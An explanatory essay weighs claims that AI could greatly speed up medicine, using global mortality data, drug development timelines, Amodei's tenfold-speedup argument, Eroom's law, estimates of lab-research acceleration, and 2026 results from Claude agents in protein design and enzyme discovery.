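# How Many Lives AI-Accelerated Medicine Could Save, and What Limits the Number

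## The argument that faster medicine justifies AI risk, and the numbers it needs

A drug commonly takes more than a decade to get from a laboratory idea to a pharmacy, while people keep dying of the disease it treats. Worldwide, about 170,000 people die each day of all causes, or some 62 million a year. Many researchers expect advanced AI to do much of the work of medical science faster than people can. Many, often the same ones, also think that such AI could cause a catastrophe, at worst the death of everyone alive. The policy argument for accepting some risk of catastrophe is that AI could prevent many of those 62 million yearly deaths, and that delaying it would give up the chance to do so.

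The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by comparing the building of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but the untreated disease adds a small risk of death every day and will be fatal before long. Critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom is responding to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom and want a global ban. His calculation covers only people now alive, and counting future generations as well would make extinction a far greater loss.

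As with surgery, whether the medical benefits of AI justify the risk depends on specific facts: how soon the treatments arrive, how many deaths they prevent, how much life they add, and what would have happened anyway. Suppose a treatment would prevent one million deaths a year once in general use, and that AI delivers it in 2040 instead of 2050. By 2050 the AI has saved ten million lives. If ordinary research would have delivered the treatment in 2042, the AI has saved only two million. If the treatment works in half as many patients, either figure halves. And if most of the patients are in their eighties with several other illnesses, each life saved may mean only two more years of life, while a vaccine for infants might add seventy. The risk that Bostrom's model accepts depends heavily on how many years of life are added.

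People who quote the figure of 170,000 a day often leave out how mortality would change without advanced AI. GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators (2025), in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, the latest round of a large international study of causes of death, found that the world's death rate fell by 30.5% between 2000 and 2023, after adjusting for changes in the population's age. That is about 1.6% a year without advanced AI, though better sanitation, higher incomes and wider use of old medicines account for part of the fall. The number of deaths still rose by 18%, from 50.7 million to 60.0 million, because the world had more people and older ones. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect the number to keep rising for decades. A forecaster who simply compares deaths in an AI future with deaths today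 therefore makes two opposing errors, crediting AI with progress that would have happened anyway and counting the growth in deaths from ageing against it.

### What counts as a life saved

Because everyone eventually dies, "lives saved" means deaths postponed past the end of a stated period, compared with what would have happened without the AI in question. If a new drug moves a woman's fatal heart attack from 2031 to 2034, she counts as a life saved in a tally that ends in 2033 but not in one that ends in 2035. Adding up yearly tallies can instead overcount, because a man who survives a heart attack at 70 and cancer at 75 appears twice in the total.

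The definition also sets an upper limit. If medicine prevented every death for ten years, it would postpone about 620 million deaths at the current rate, equal to roughly 7.6% of the 8.2 billion people alive in 2025. Any realistic estimate for a decade must be well below that, because treatments take time to arrive and some people die in car crashes and wars.

### The path of one drug

Researchers usually begin work on a drug with a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that they think they can act on to treat a disease. Chemists and biologists look for compounds that affect the target, then modify the best of them, sometimes thousands of times, until they have one that is potent, lasts long enough in the body and looks safe. They then test this compound, called the candidate, in animals to look for toxic effects and work out a first dose for people.

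Human testing then goes through three phases. Phase 1 typically involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and mainly tests safety and dose. In Phase 2, investigators give the drug to a larger group of patients, often a few hundred, and look for first signs of benefit. Phase 3 is meant to prove that the drug works. Hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the new drug or a comparison treatment, usually at random, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the drug. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Meanwhile, its engineers have to learn to make the drug reliably in bulk. After approval, doctors have to prescribe it and somebody has to pay for it.

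OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the time from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the case for AI in medicine, but it took its drug development figures from earlier studies, and others give similar ones. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, give a range of 10 to 15 years from idea to pharmacy.

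Most of that time is spent on testing in people. The median innovative drug spends 8.3 years in clinical development, according to OpenAI's figures, which leaves very roughly three to seven years for everything before the first human volunteer. Trials have been getting longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months (about seven and a half years) in 2014–2018. The FDA's review has shortened, from 26.6 months in 1992 to 9.9 months. Only 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach approval, so a company has to start about a dozen human testing programmes to get one new medicine.

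Trials take years partly because patients vary. Epstein and Niazi point to differences in age, genes, diet, other illnesses and earlier treatment, any of which can hide a benefit or expose a danger that a small test would miss. Trials also take years because investigators have to wait for endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures, such as death, a fracture or the growth of a tumour. Suppose that 2% of the patients in a heart trial have a heart attack each year, and that the investigators need to see 600 heart attacks to tell whether the drug makes a difference. With 10,000 patients they will see about 200 a year, so the trial will last three years however intelligent the people or machines running it are.

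Researchers can shorten the wait for a trial's results by enrolling more patients. They can also switch to a surrogate endpoint, an earlier biological sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. A surrogate can produce results in months. But a drug that improves the sign may not improve the outcome, and this is most uncertain for a new kind of drug. Epstein and Niazi argue that a real trial is necessary when, for example, an Alzheimer's mechanism looks convincing in a model but nobody has shown that it alters the disease.

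### Lag and throughput

In drug development, "twice as fast" can mean halving the lag, which is the time from the start of work on a treatment to its use by patients, or doubling the throughput, which is the number of treatments the process produces each year. One can change without the other. For example, the process could produce more treatments each year without getting any one of them to patients sooner.

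Suppose a drug industry starts enough projects each year to yield 50 successful drugs, each of which takes 13 years to reach patients. If AI doubles the number of successful projects started each year but they still take 13 years, patients see no difference for the first 13 years, because the drugs reaching them come from projects that began before the AI. After that, they get 100 new drugs a year instead of 50.

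Now suppose that AI doesn't change the number of projects but cuts the lag of new ones to 8 years. The new projects begin to deliver drugs after year 8, while the older ones are still delivering theirs, so patients get 100 drugs a year for five years. Then the older projects run out and the rate falls back to 50. By then patients have gained 250 drugs, a five-year lead that lasts but stops growing.

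Which improvement is better depends on the period. Over the first ten years, the shorter lag brings patients 100 extra drugs and the higher throughput brings none. Over thirty years, the shorter lag brings 250 and the higher throughput 850. Real AI would also help with projects already under way, so the contrast would be less stark. The lag is especially important to the argument for taking risks with AI, because that argument is usually about people alive now who may not have thirty years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Patients could see that much progress within the decade only if the lag also shrank a great deal.

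### Deaths by cause and by income

The World Health Organization's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) counts 61 million deaths in 2023. The GBD collaborators put the total for that year at 60.0 million, and Ritchie and Mathieu give 63 million for 2025. These totals work out to between 164,000 and 173,000 deaths a day, so the usual figure of 170,000 is sound.

The causes of death are less certain, because many poor countries do not reliably record them. The GBD collaborators fill the gaps with statistical models and "verbal autopsies", in which interviewers ask relatives about the dead person's symptoms. The broad shares are still clear enough for a rough estimate. Noncommunicable diseases (chronic conditions such as heart disease, cancer and dementia) caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to *Public health round-up* (2026), a WHO news digest. Infections, together with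 maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions, account for about 17% in the GBD collaborators' figures. Injuries make up most of the rest, and their share was 8.0% in 2017, according to an earlier round of the same project, *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality for 282 causes of death*.

Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood, is the leading cause of death. It killed 9.5 million people in 2023, or 16% of all who died. Stroke killed 6.8 million, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition) 3.6 million, lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia 2.7 million, dementia 2.1 million, diabetes 2.0 million and lung cancer 1.8 million. Dementia deaths have tripled since 2000, as Global Issues reported in *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). A cure for ischaemic heart disease would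 still leave more than four-fifths of the world's deaths, and even the ten leading causes account for only 54%. A forecast that AI will prevent most deaths within a decade would therefore come true only with dozens of separate successes or a treatment for ageing.

WHO's lists of the ten leading causes in each country income group show that the pattern changes with national income. "Communicable" here includes maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions.

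| Countries by income | Communicable causes in the top ten | Prominent causes in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | Lower respiratory infections first; malaria, tuberculosis and HIV all in the top ten |
| Lower-middle | 4 | Ischaemic heart disease, stroke and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in the top three places |
| Upper-middle | 2 | Ischaemic heart disease first; dementia fifth |
| High | 1 | Ischaemic heart disease and stroke in the top two places; dementia third |

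Even in the poorest group of countries, communicable causes fell below half of all deaths for the first time in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with WHO's statement that people there are still "far more likely" to die of a communicable disease than of a noncommunicable one. Chronic disease is no longer mainly a problem of rich countries, since low- and middle-income countries have 73% of the world's deaths from noncommunicable disease, according to WHO's *The #SilentKillers*.

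A count of deaths gives a newborn's death the same weight as a ninety-year-old's, so the GBD study also estimates years of life lost. For each death, it counts the further years a person of that age could expect under the lowest death rates found in any country. In 2023 the total was 1.81 billion years, or about 30 per death. The average was about 54 years per death for communicable, maternal, newborn and nutritional causes, and about 25 for everything else. Disorders of newborns accounted for the most years lost, although heart disease killed the most people. The average age at death was 80.9 for women and 74.8 for men in high-income countries, compared with 38.0 and 35.6 in sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the dead are small children. Years of life lost overstate the benefit of curing a disease of old age, because a patient who survives one illness at 80 often has others and will not have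 the low death rates that the estimate assumes.

Some of these deaths could be prevented without new discoveries. Doctors can already treat malaria, tuberculosis and most pneumonia, and for decades they have had cheap drugs for high blood pressure, a major cause of heart attacks and strokes. Yet almost half of the roughly 1.3 billion people with high blood pressure do not know they have it, and WHO estimates that only one in five adults with the condition has it under control. Developing new drugs faster would do little for the rest unless the way people are diagnosed and treated also changed.

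## Where the tenfold speedup claim comes from

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 comes from his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he ran an AI company, tries to derive the speedup from how biologists have made discoveries. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century" because medicine would make the whole century's progress within a few years. He also says that his predictions are guesses and could easily be wrong.

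### Powerful AI and the limits of intelligence

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei defines as a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can use a computer as a remote employee would, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and direct laboratory robots or human technicians. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he thought its arrival was likely if AI kept improving at its established pace for another year or two. The 5 to 10 years would then start in 2027 or 2028, and the progress he forecasts would be complete between 2032 and 2038.

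Amodei uses the economists' idea of marginal returns to estimate how much such a system would speed up science. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei similarly asks how much extra intelligence would help with a task, and what else the task needs.

Amodei names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The laws of physics also limit what anyone can do. In biology, he thinks slow experiments, poor data and complexity matter most in the laboratory, and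 human rules matter once trials begin. He expects these limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces months of work on animals.

Many biologists doubt that AI can do this because they think it can analyse their data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool, whereas powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, having robots or people carry them out, and inventing new methods.

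### The discovery argument

Amodei's argument rests on a small number of major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are methods for measuring or altering living things. His examples include CRISPR, which lets researchers edit chosen genes; cheap genome sequencing; better microscopes; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and re-engineer them to attack a cancer. He thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these methods because so many other projects use them.

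He then gives several reasons to think more talent would bring such discoveries sooner. Very few researchers make them, and often the same people make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Other scientists' lack of interest delayed some discoveries, including the work behind mRNA vaccines. The successful projects were often small and cheap, so a shortage of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

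Millions of AI researchers could supply the missing talent. Amodei thinks that most discoveries do not depend on one another, so the AIs could also work on many at once. He concludes that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten a year, it would make 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years, as many as people alone would make in 50 to 100 years.

If major discoveries came ten times as fast but drove only half of all progress, and the other half continued at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. For overall progress to be ten times as fast, everything else in biology would have to speed up just as much. For patients to benefit within the decade, Amodei must also be right that very effective drugs get through trials in about a year and that medicines generally get used once they exist.

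### Why not a hundred years in one

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as high a rate. His objection to the one-year version is therefore about the delay before results arrive, not the rate of progress.

Suppose a new treatment needs four rounds of mouse experiments lasting six months each, and researchers can only design each round after seeing the results of the last. More copies of the AI can run hundreds of such projects at once, but each project will still take two years. Better choices of experiment might cut the four rounds to three. Amodei believes some minimum number of rounds will always remain, because researchers cannot find out everything about living things by reasoning.

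### What he expects to follow

Amodei lists what he thinks medicine could achieve within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

| Area | Forecast | Difficulties he allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving resistant strains; poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
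| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening; cures for most living patients | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Damage that has already happened |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | None named |
| Mental illness | Cure or prevention of most of it | Conditions that come from the brain's structure |
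| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |

For cancer, he points out that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and says that human science is therefore on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. On that trend, the compressed century would leave between 13% and 36% of today's cancer death rate, rather than 5%. To reach 95% within a century's worth of progress, the death rate would have to fall by about 3% a year.

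He also extrapolates from the trend in life expectancy. It rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would bring it to 150. He accepts, though, that slowing ageing is a different problem from preventing early deaths.

### What laboratory leaders have said since

Amodei repeated the tenfold figure on *60 Minutes* in 2025. In September 2026 he again predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). He went further that November in a video for investors, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). In 2024 he had forecast only improved treatment for heart disease, and had warned that existing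 damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The new timeline is also tighter. If powerful AI is still a year or two away and the work then takes 5 to 10 years, the wait is 6 to 12 years rather than less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible.

Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold and led Google DeepMind until August 2026, has been about as optimistic. Asked in 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he answered, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not" (Business Today, *AI could kill all disease in just 10 years*, 2025). By February 2026 he was talking of a "new golden era of discovery" that would follow a shakeout of 10 or 15 years (Lichtenberg, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance'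 ahead*, 2026). When he stopped running DeepMind day to day, he told staff he would put more effort into Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-design company (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

Isomorphic's own timeline shows how much would have to change. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and said it was moving its first drugs towards clinical trials. If one enters trials in 2027 and clinical development takes the median 8.3 years, it will reach approval in 2035.

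Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, expects much less than a tenfold speedup. He thinks new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. That would make development 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast and produce twice as many drugs from the same number of candidates. His estimate may be lower partly because he had in mind models that drug companies could soon use, rather than millions of tireless geniuses.

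All three men run companies that would profit if investors and the public believed them. Lloyd Price, an adviser on health-technology deals, called AI companies' move into health care "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" in Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026). He often hears people ask which AI breakthrough has directly led to a drug.

### Were the discoveries late for want of talent?

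A late discovery supports Amodei's view only if researchers already had the tools and data to make it earlier. CRISPR is a weaker example than he suggests. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium, but they did not know what the repeats did. In 2005 three groups reported that the stretches between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, which suggested an immune system. They could find the match because biologists had by then sequenced many viruses and bacteria, whereas in 1987 nobody had sequenced the whole genome of any bacterium.

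An experiment confirmed the immune function in 2007, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could direct one of the system's proteins to cut DNA wherever they chose. About 18 of the 25 years passed before anyone had good evidence of what the repeats were for, and missing data was a large part of the reason. More talent could probably have shortened the remaining seven. Patients then waited another 11 years, until late 2023, for regulators to approve the first CRISPR treatment.

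Amodei's other reasons also have rival explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery usually get more money, better equipment and stronger students, so they might well make a second even if equally able people were common. Historians also remember the small, cheap projects that succeeded. We would have to count the ingenious small projects that failed, too, to know whether a shortage of ingenuity was what limited discovery.

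His best answer is that most of the major discoveries are tools, and that AI could invent tools. He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought that progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". But this weakens his claim that most discoveries are independent. If discovering CRISPR's function depended on cheap sequencing, an AI in 1987 would first have had to develop the sequencing machines, get people to build them and collect the data. The more discoveries depend on earlier ones like this, the less AI gains by working on many at once.

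In September 2026 Anthropic gave an example of what AI can do when the data already exist. About 950 AI agents took 21 hours to search a huge DNA database and find an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). By early October nobody knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Anthropic's model (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

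The search supports Amodei's belief that existing databases hold discoveries nobody has noticed, though the Copenhagen team's work suggests that people would have found this one anyway. The search is also only the start of the process, and has taken the agents about as far as the Japanese researchers got in 1987. The next step is to find out what the system does, which takes experiments.

### Eroom's law

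Since 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, has halved roughly every nine years, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts. The analyst Jack Scannell, who puts the total fall at about a hundredfold by 2010, and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. If drug development had mainly lacked researchers and tools, it should have become far more productive over this period, because it gained a great deal of both. Some of its tools improved as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing improved faster. A new drug now costs more than $3.5 billion in research and development, according to *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024).

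Yao (2021), in *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, lists three of the main causes that Scannell's group proposed. New drugs have to improve on old ones, so a new blood pressure pill must compete with several good, cheap ones. Regulators demand more evidence. And companies came to rely on screening many compounds against a single target, although biologists often understood the disease too poorly to choose the target well.

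Better tools can fail to produce more medicines when researchers choose poor targets. A machine that screens a million compounds will find some that act on the chosen protein. If that protein has little to do with the disease, the drug will still fail, probably after years of trials. An AI that only designed molecules faster would have the same problem.

At the historical rate of decline, a tenfold gain in drugs per dollar would offset about 30 years of Eroom's law. The difficulty of beating existing drugs would also grow faster in a compressed century, because it depends on how many good drugs exist. Researchers who made 50 years of progress in five years would face 50 years' worth of added difficulty in the same five years.

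Optimists can reply that Eroom's law measures cost, not speed. The number of new drugs each year did not collapse because companies kept spending more, and AI could make much of the research labour cheap. The law also counts every approval equally, regardless of how much the drug helps patients. Amodei notes that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half, so medicine and public health kept improving while drugs became more expensive to develop. The decline in efficiency may also have stopped. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap*, which analyses the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023, finds that efficiency has recently stabilised, but treats the improvement as temporary.

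Amodei's view of powerful AI suggests a more direct answer, which is that it would help biologists understand diseases well enough to choose the right targets. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he therefore expects new drugs to have larger benefits and fewer safety problems, though he warns that they will overload the approval system unless governments reform it. If he is right, AI would remove one of the causes of Eroom's law. But no improvement in tools has done so yet, which is a good reason not to assume that ten times as much research will produce ten times as much medicine.

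## Estimating how much faster laboratory research can go

Amodei accepts that slow experiments will hold back powerful AI, but he doesn't estimate in his essay how much of a laboratory project is spent waiting for them. In August 2025, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna attempted to estimate this in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divided a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Eight are mental work, such as designing experiments and analysing data, and one, carrying out the experiments, is physical. They then looked for studies that gave a figure for how much faster AI or robots did any of these tasks, and found 20 figures in 16 publications.

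Most of the figures were either below 3x or very high (above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for mental ones). Hebenstreit and colleagues used the low figures to estimate how much existing AI could speed up a whole project, and chose 2x for both physical and mental work. The high figures came from advanced systems doing narrow tasks. The group used them to estimate the speedup from a future AI that does expert research with little or no supervision, and chose 25x for physical work and 100x for mental work.

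They call those last two numbers conservative because some of the published figures are higher. But, as the group acknowledges, researchers are more likely to publish a large speedup than a disappointing one. A system that analyses data 100 times as fast also may not help researchers decide which experiment to do. The 2x is dated too, because the search ended in March 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since.

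### How waiting limits the speedup

To get from tasks to a whole project, the group uses a simple formula:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ speedup) + incompressible time

Incompressible time is time that no amount of intelligence can remove, such as the weeks a tumour takes to grow in a mouse. The group's example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of mental work and 12 of physical work, 3 of which they assume are incompressible. If mental work goes 100 times as fast and the compressible physical work 25 times as fast, the 24 months shrink to about a week and the other 9 to 11 days. With the 3 incompressible months, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time.

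That result requires both kinds of speedup. If AI did the mental work 100 times as fast but people did the laboratory work at their usual pace, the project would take 12.2 months, a speedup of 3x. With robots doing the laboratory work 25 times as fast and scientists thinking at their usual pace, it would still take 27.4 months.

The tenfold figure matches Amodei's, but it depends heavily on the assumption of 3 months. The group also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which took 72 months on average, with about 52 spent on mental work and 20 on physical work. Nobody recorded how many of the 20 were incompressible. If 12 were, because the researchers had to breed animals and wait for the effects of a treatment, the future AI would need half a month for the mental work, a third of a month for the compressible laboratory work, and 12 months for the rest. The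 total is 12.8 months, a speedup of 5.6x.

| Project | Incompressible time | Speedup of mental and physical work | New length | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 3 months | 2x and 2x | 19.5 months | 1.8x |
| 36 months | 3 months | 100x and 25x | 3.6 months | 10x |
| 72 months | 12 months | 2x and 2x | 42 months | 1.7x |
| 72 months | 12 months | 10x and 3x | 19.9 months | 3.6x |
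| 72 months | 12 months | 100x and 25x | 12.8 months | 5.6x |
| 72 months | 12 months | Unlimited | 12 months | 6x |

Once AI is very fast, further increases in its speed make little difference. Raising the speedups from 100x and 25x to infinity only increases the longer project's overall speedup from 5.6x to 6x. The result therefore depends much more on the 12-month figure than on any further increase in AI speed.

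The eight researchers doubted that AI would reach such speeds. Seven thought 25x was too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought 100x was too high for coming up with hypotheses. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments also thought 100x was too high. They found large speedups more plausible for paperwork. Half thought 100x was plausible for writing papers, and four out of seven thought it was plausible for ethics approval. If they are right, something like the 3.6x in the table is a better guess than 5.6x, though the 10x and 3x used to calculate it only illustrate their scepticism.

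Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, and three of them had published the project in question in the same journal, *Immunity*. They know where the time in a project goes, but they have no special knowledge of future AI. Amodei would say that they were thinking of AI as a tool, but the questionnaire asked them to imagine an AI that makes its own decisions and controls robots, and their objections were often about things that such an AI could not change. One had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had measured an effect three months after treatment.

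The formula also counts some waiting for other people as mental work. Ethics committees take between 50 and 138 days on average to approve a study, but in the formula they would take about a day at 100x. If they still took three months, the 72-month project would speed up by 4.6x instead of 5.6x. Peer review also took 17 weeks in one study, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. This delay matters less to patients, because scientists can post their results online immediately and a drug company doesn't have to publish before taking the next step. Publication was one of the longest tasks in the eight researchers' projects, so some of the time that AI saves in the calculation wouldn't bring treatments to patients any sooner.

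### What is slow at the bench

*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, describes what takes time in ordinary molecular biology. Most experiments begin with cloning, in which a biologist copies a piece of DNA, pastes it into a larger loop and puts the loop into living cells. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole process can take a week. Cells then have to grow. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists use to copy DNA, divides about every 20 minutes at best, while human cells divide about once a day. Turning one cell into a million takes 20 doublings, or less than seven hours for *E. coli* and almost three weeks for human cells.

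Better methods would shorten some of this waiting. A salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles every 9.4 minutes, and McCarty thinks that faster-growing bacteria, or a way of copying DNA without cells, could take a day or two off many experiments. Amodei expects AI to invent tools of this sort. Human cells are harder to replace when the purpose of the experiment is to learn how they behave.

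Animals are slower again. A mouse takes two to three months to go from conception to breeding age, and about two years to grow old. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the AI news site Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. Researchers can study more monkeys at once, but they still have to wait for them to die. (Whether animals predict what a drug will do in people is a separate problem, which affects success rates more than speed.)

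Experiments also fail, and biologists often can't repeat even common ones. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who leads the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. His team took six months to find that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with an enzyme. An AI might have suspected the gasket sooner, but Rodriques points out that a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that shouldn't have been there.

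Money limits the number of experiments. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has been flat or rising since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a gene of 3,000 letters, so each new design costs about $300 before testing. At that price, a million AI designs would cost $300 million in DNA alone. Amodei argues that money was seldom the obstacle to great discoveries, but it could become one if ideas became much easier to produce and DNA did not become much cheaper.

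### Automated laboratories

Robots can already do some bench work, and the speedup depends on what one compares them with. These are some of the figures that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected, together with their baselines:

| Work | With AI or robots | Without | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 72 hours | 120 hours | 1.7x |
| A protein engineering project | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 1x to 2x |
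| 688 chemistry experiments | 8 days | Half a day each | 43x |
| Finding which genes differ in activity between samples | 5 minutes | 10 to 12 hours | 120x to 140x |
| A research project done entirely on computers | 8 hours | 7 to 14 weeks | 150x to 300x |

Most of the 43-fold increase in throughput in the chemistry experiments came from handling 16 samples at once. The robot also worked through the night, so it completed about 2.7 batches in the time a chemist doing two experiments a day would have taken to do one experiment. Research in which each experiment depended on the last would therefore have gone only about 2.7 times as fast. If the robots in the 72-month project gave a speedup of 2.7x instead of 25x, the whole project would go 4.7 times as fast rather than 5.6.

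In the protein engineering project, the robots and AI took six months, including the time materials spent in the post. The researchers thought they could do it in two months with better planning, and in one or two weeks if the equipment ran continuously. Forecasts of very fast laboratories often rely on estimates like these rather than on measured times. The 150x to 300x speedup for computer research is a fair measure of elapsed time, but part of it comes from including the nights and weekends when human researchers are not working.

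A company using AI reported that it took 18 months to go from the start of discovery to a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. This usually takes at least five or six years, so the speedup was more than 3x. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite this result to support their estimate of a 2x speedup from existing AI. But it comes from a single project, and the comparison is with drugs in general, some of which were probably harder to find.

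Robots are still poor at much of laboratory work. Kimmel told Transformer that biology, unlike manufacturing, requires many small decisions based on faint signals, and that nobody can yet reproduce the human hand. For example, a machine that moves liquid between plastic plates cannot hold a wriggling mouse pup. Better AI would help with the decisions, but people would still have to develop and build the hardware.

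### What AI agents did in 2026

The most striking results of 2026 were in design and analysis, and several involved Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In one, Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. Designing a binder from scratch has historically taken months per target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. In one version of the test, Claude had a 48-hour session and up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips, enough to run about 260 chips for the whole session. If design used to take two months, this made it 30 times faster.

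A laboratory then had to make the proteins and test them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs worked across 15 targets, but the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the proteins, judged Claude to be at least as good as an expert at running protein design software, but added that AI could not yet "solve all diseases".

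Other agents have matched experts at planning experiments. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that in ten tests, experts rated cloning protocols written by an agent called Biomni about 4.5 out of 5, similar to protocols written by human experts. Biomni can presumably write a protocol much faster than a person, but the cloning itself will still take up to a week.

The search in which about 950 Claude agents found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR is the clearest example of fast analysis followed by slow experiments. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* explains why Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues thought AI could help. DNA databases double in size every four years, and ordinary software can only sort them by features specified in advance. An expert has to look at the sequences to notice anything unexpected, and there are too few experts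 to look at billions of them.

Anthropic's scientists asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, then counted the repeats and checked the literature before reporting it.

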